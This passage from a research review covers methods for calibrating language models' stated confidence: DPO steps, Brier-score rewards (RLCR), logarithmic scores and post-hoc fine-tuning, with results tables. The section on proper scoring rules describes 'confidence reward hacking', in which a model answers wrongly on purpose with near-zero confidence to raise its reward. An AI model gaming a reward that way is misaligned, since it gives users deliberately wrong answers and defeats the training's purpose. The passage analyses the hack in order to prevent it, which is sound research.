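On FactBench, a set of general requests for information, the DPO step improved the ranking of claims but not ECE. On biographies it improved both, but part of that improvement only made up for losses in the earlier stages, and the final model still had a higher ECE than the original. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's good scores to uniformly low confidence in a test where it was often wrong. That could explain its low ECE but not its AUROC, which would have been near 0.5 if its confidence were uniform. The method's clearest benefit on biographies is that far more of the claims are true.

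Both methods need a fact-checker with access to evidence, which is expensive and only suits factual writing. Zhang and colleagues reduced the cost by using a frozen copy of the model as the checker instead of GPT-4o. The results were slightly worse than with GPT-4o but still better than with the strongest earlier method, which compares repeated samples.

### Proper scoring rules as rewards

Ordinary RLVR pays as much for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state a confidence *q* after its answer and subtract the Brier score from the reward. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With *a* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

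$$a - (q - a)^2.$$

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.7, the average penalty from the second term is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it states 1, the penalty is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.30, so the model is penalised less for stating the true probability.

The reward must also favour correct answers. With the Brier score alone, a model could give an absurd answer, state zero confidence and receive a perfect score. The first term prevents this by rewarding correctness. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, 0.16 for one with a 40% chance, and zero for a deliberately wrong one.

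Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic score, the expected reward for an honest model is

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is negative when *p* is below about 0.65. On harder questions, the model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose with a confidence close to zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and report that it occurs selectively in practical datasets. They show that the Brier term is safe as long as its weight is no greater than that of the correctness term.

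Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to exams that penalise wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, a pass 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*), answering has a higher expected score than passing only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. For a model that answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds *t*, the RLCR reward equals a weighted average of its scores on all such exams, with penalties ranging from zero to arbitrarily large. RLCR thus removes the incentive to guess that ordinary benchmarks create.

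*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) applies a logarithmic score to the model's confidence in an answer it has already given. This score penalises extreme overconfidence far more heavily than the Brier score does. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the average penalty is 0.61 at a stated confidence of 0.7 and 1.39 at 0.99. Tan and colleagues note that this method, like LoVeC, treats accuracy as secondary to calibration.

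Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions about facts spread over several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the prompt often showed that evidence was missing. They tested the model on six other datasets, covering trivia, maths, science and everyday knowledge.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Other tests, accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
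|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR and a separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR model's accuracy and ECE add up to 100% on HotpotQA, so it was evidently certain of every answer. RLCR was almost as accurate, and its confidence helped indicate which answers were correct. A separate model that learned to predict the RLVR model's errors did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA but worse elsewhere, and using it doubles the number of large models a developer has to run.

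These experiments start from a base model, so they show that reinforcement learning need not cause overconfidence, but not that RLCR can restore calibration after preference optimisation.

RLCR also gives one confidence score for the whole answer, which is of little use when a biography contains nine true claims and one false one. Liu and Wang tried to extend it by rewarding each claim for being correct and for having a well-calibrated confidence score. This worked poorly, with about 95% of the model's confidence scores ending up above 0.9. Sampling more answers per prompt and giving false claims more weight helped only a little.

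GRPO may fail to keep models calibrated for two reasons. As the model improves, its true claims outnumber its false ones, so it can earn reward by expressing high confidence in all of them. GRPO also compares whole answers that make different claims, so most of the difference in reward comes from which claims are true, and this obscures the signal about confidence. DPO on pairs with the same claims avoids both problems.

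Yet Zhang and colleagues did get GRPO to work on long answers. They used a logarithmic score averaged over sentences, and calibration error on biographies was 11.1%, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Their reward was mostly about confidence, while Liu and Wang's also rewarded correct claims. This difference can't fully explain the results, because training confidence alone with GRPO didn't improve AUROC for Liu and Wang either. A proper scoring rule can evidently work on long answers, but the details of the reward seem to matter a great deal.

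### Fine-tuning after preference optimisation

Many developers start from a released model whose earlier versions are unavailable, so they can't change its preference training. Xiao and colleagues propose repairing such models afterwards.

Critical accuracy is the highest accuracy that a given kind of model can reach with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Models below it are in the "calibratable" range and can in theory become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Models above it have to accept some calibration error or give up some accuracy. If the critical accuracy were 60%, a model at 55% could be perfectly calibrated and stay as accurate, but one at 70% could not.

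This theory has limited practical use, because nobody knows how to calculate the critical accuracy of a real model. Xiao and colleagues infer from the success of their repair that preference-trained models usually lie in the calibratable range. Even a model in the upper range can bring the ordinary ECE to zero, without changing any answers, by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. The trade-off therefore reflects particular ways of training more than a limit on what is possible.

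To restore calibration, the researchers fine-tuned four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, using ordinary cross-entropy on the correct letter. They compared the result with temperature scaling on similar questions and on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data. The table gives ECE for the chosen option in per cent.

| Model | Similar questions: original | Temperature | Fine-tuned | ARC-Challenge: original | Temperature | Fine-tuned |
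|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

Fine-tuning lowered expected calibration error (ECE) to between 2% and 7% in every case. But on ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did about as well as fine-tuning for the Tulu model and better for Vicuna. Temperature scaling also had lower error than fine-tuning on similar questions for all four models when error was measured across every answer option, not just the chosen one.

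The large advantage for the Tulu model on similar questions may be partly due to a poorly fitted temperature. Jin and colleagues reduced the same model's ECE to 2.2% on multiple-choice exams with temperature scaling alone. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning also comes from higher accuracy. Vicuna's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by 9.4 points while its ECE fell by only 5.2 points, so its confidence may not have fallen.

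Xiao and colleagues also tried a stronger version that trains the model to predict the question text too. This raised the Tulu model's accuracy on similar questions from 62% to 83%, but only from 78% to 80% on ARC-Challenge, so most of what it learned was probably specific to the training datasets. To limit overconfidence, they grouped the training questions by the model's confidence, measured its accuracy in each group and adjusted its confidence towards that accuracy. The Tulu model's final ECE was 9.0%, better than the original but well above the 2.4% from the simpler repair.

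### Costs in accuracy and preference scores

Calibration training rarely reduced accuracy by much in the papers that introduced these methods. The last column of the table compares each model with one given the same kind of training without the calibration part, or with the same model before its calibration was repaired.

| Method | Confidence it trains | What it needs besides preference data | Change in accuracy (points) |
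|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-M | Stated | Nothing | +0.3 |
| PPO-C | Stated | Nothing | −0.5 |
| CDPO | Stated | Nothing | +1.0 |
| CATTO | Token | Known answers | +0.5 |
| Liu and Wang's DPO step | Stated, per claim | Fact-checker | +4.4 |
| RLCR | Stated | Known answers | −0.9 |
| Xiao and colleagues' simpler repair | Token | Known answers | +2.2 |

Some of the gains from CDPO, the DPO step and the repair come from additional training rather than better calibration. Zhang and colleagues report that LoVeC left the factual accuracy and length of answers unchanged.

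Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, having tested Rewarding Doubt and RLCR on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models while developing a rival method. Rewarding Doubt lowered the Mistral model's average accuracy over four datasets from 42.9% to 29.1%, whereas RLCR lowered it by only 2 points. Rewarding Doubt caused no such loss with Qwen. Researchers may tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own, but the Mistral result fits the warning that a reward for confidence alone doesn't protect accuracy.

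The calibration methods also preserved preference scores fairly well. On Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges answers to 500 technical requests, Leng and colleagues' Llama3-8B scored 10.0 after instruction tuning and 14.6 after PPO. PPO-M scored 14.1 and PPO-C 13.7, so each kept most of the gain. CDPO raised Mistral-7B's score from 13.4 to 15.9, while ordinary DPO on the same data raised it to 14.3. Xiao and colleagues' simpler fix changed AlpacaEval scores by at most 1.3 points. These benchmarks don't require a confidence score, so they don't test whether users would like answers that express more doubt.

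### Transfer to new tasks

The model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on, but 0.21 on other datasets. An ECE of 0.21 is about half the base model's error, but still too large to take the stated percentages literally.

Yu and colleagues found a similar weakness after training on HotpotQA and testing on that dataset and three others. RLCR's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.68 to 0.70, depending on the model, compared with 0.74 to 0.79 for the untrained models' sampling confidence. A developer who can sample several answers may therefore detect errors better without calibration training. They also found that after RLCR, a model could state quite different confidence in replies that gave the same answer. Their own method rewards right answers for agreeing with the model's other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing, and uses that agreement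 to measure confidence. It had the highest average AUROC for all three models.

Parikh and colleagues trained on MMLU and tested on five other datasets. CATTO's average ECE was 22.2%, against 27.9% for DPO. But the models' accuracy on these datasets was so low that the result is weak evidence about normal use. On one dataset with three possible labels, both were right only 39% of the time.

LoVeC transferred better. After DPO, its calibration error was 5.4% on the dataset used for training and 4.0% on passages about subjects from another dataset, PopQA. Zhang and colleagues also report competitive results on short trivia questions. But all these tasks concern facts people can look up, so the results don't show whether the method would help with code or legal reasoning.

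### Use by developers

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the developer Cohere's research lab, Cohere Labs, trains a model to state its confidence both before and after it reasons. For example, if the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for its first estimate is 0.75 in every attempt. The target for its second estimate is 1 in the attempts that succeeded and 0 in the others. The method adds Brier scores for both estimates to the usual reward for a right answer.

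The researchers tested this on 7- and 30-billion-parameter models built on Cohere's own designs. On maths problems, the smaller model's ECE was about half that of the best alternative with a single estimate, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. These research experiments don't show that Cohere uses the method in its products.

Other developers may use calibration training without saying so. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in leading models' documentation, so users can't tell from it whether any such training worked.
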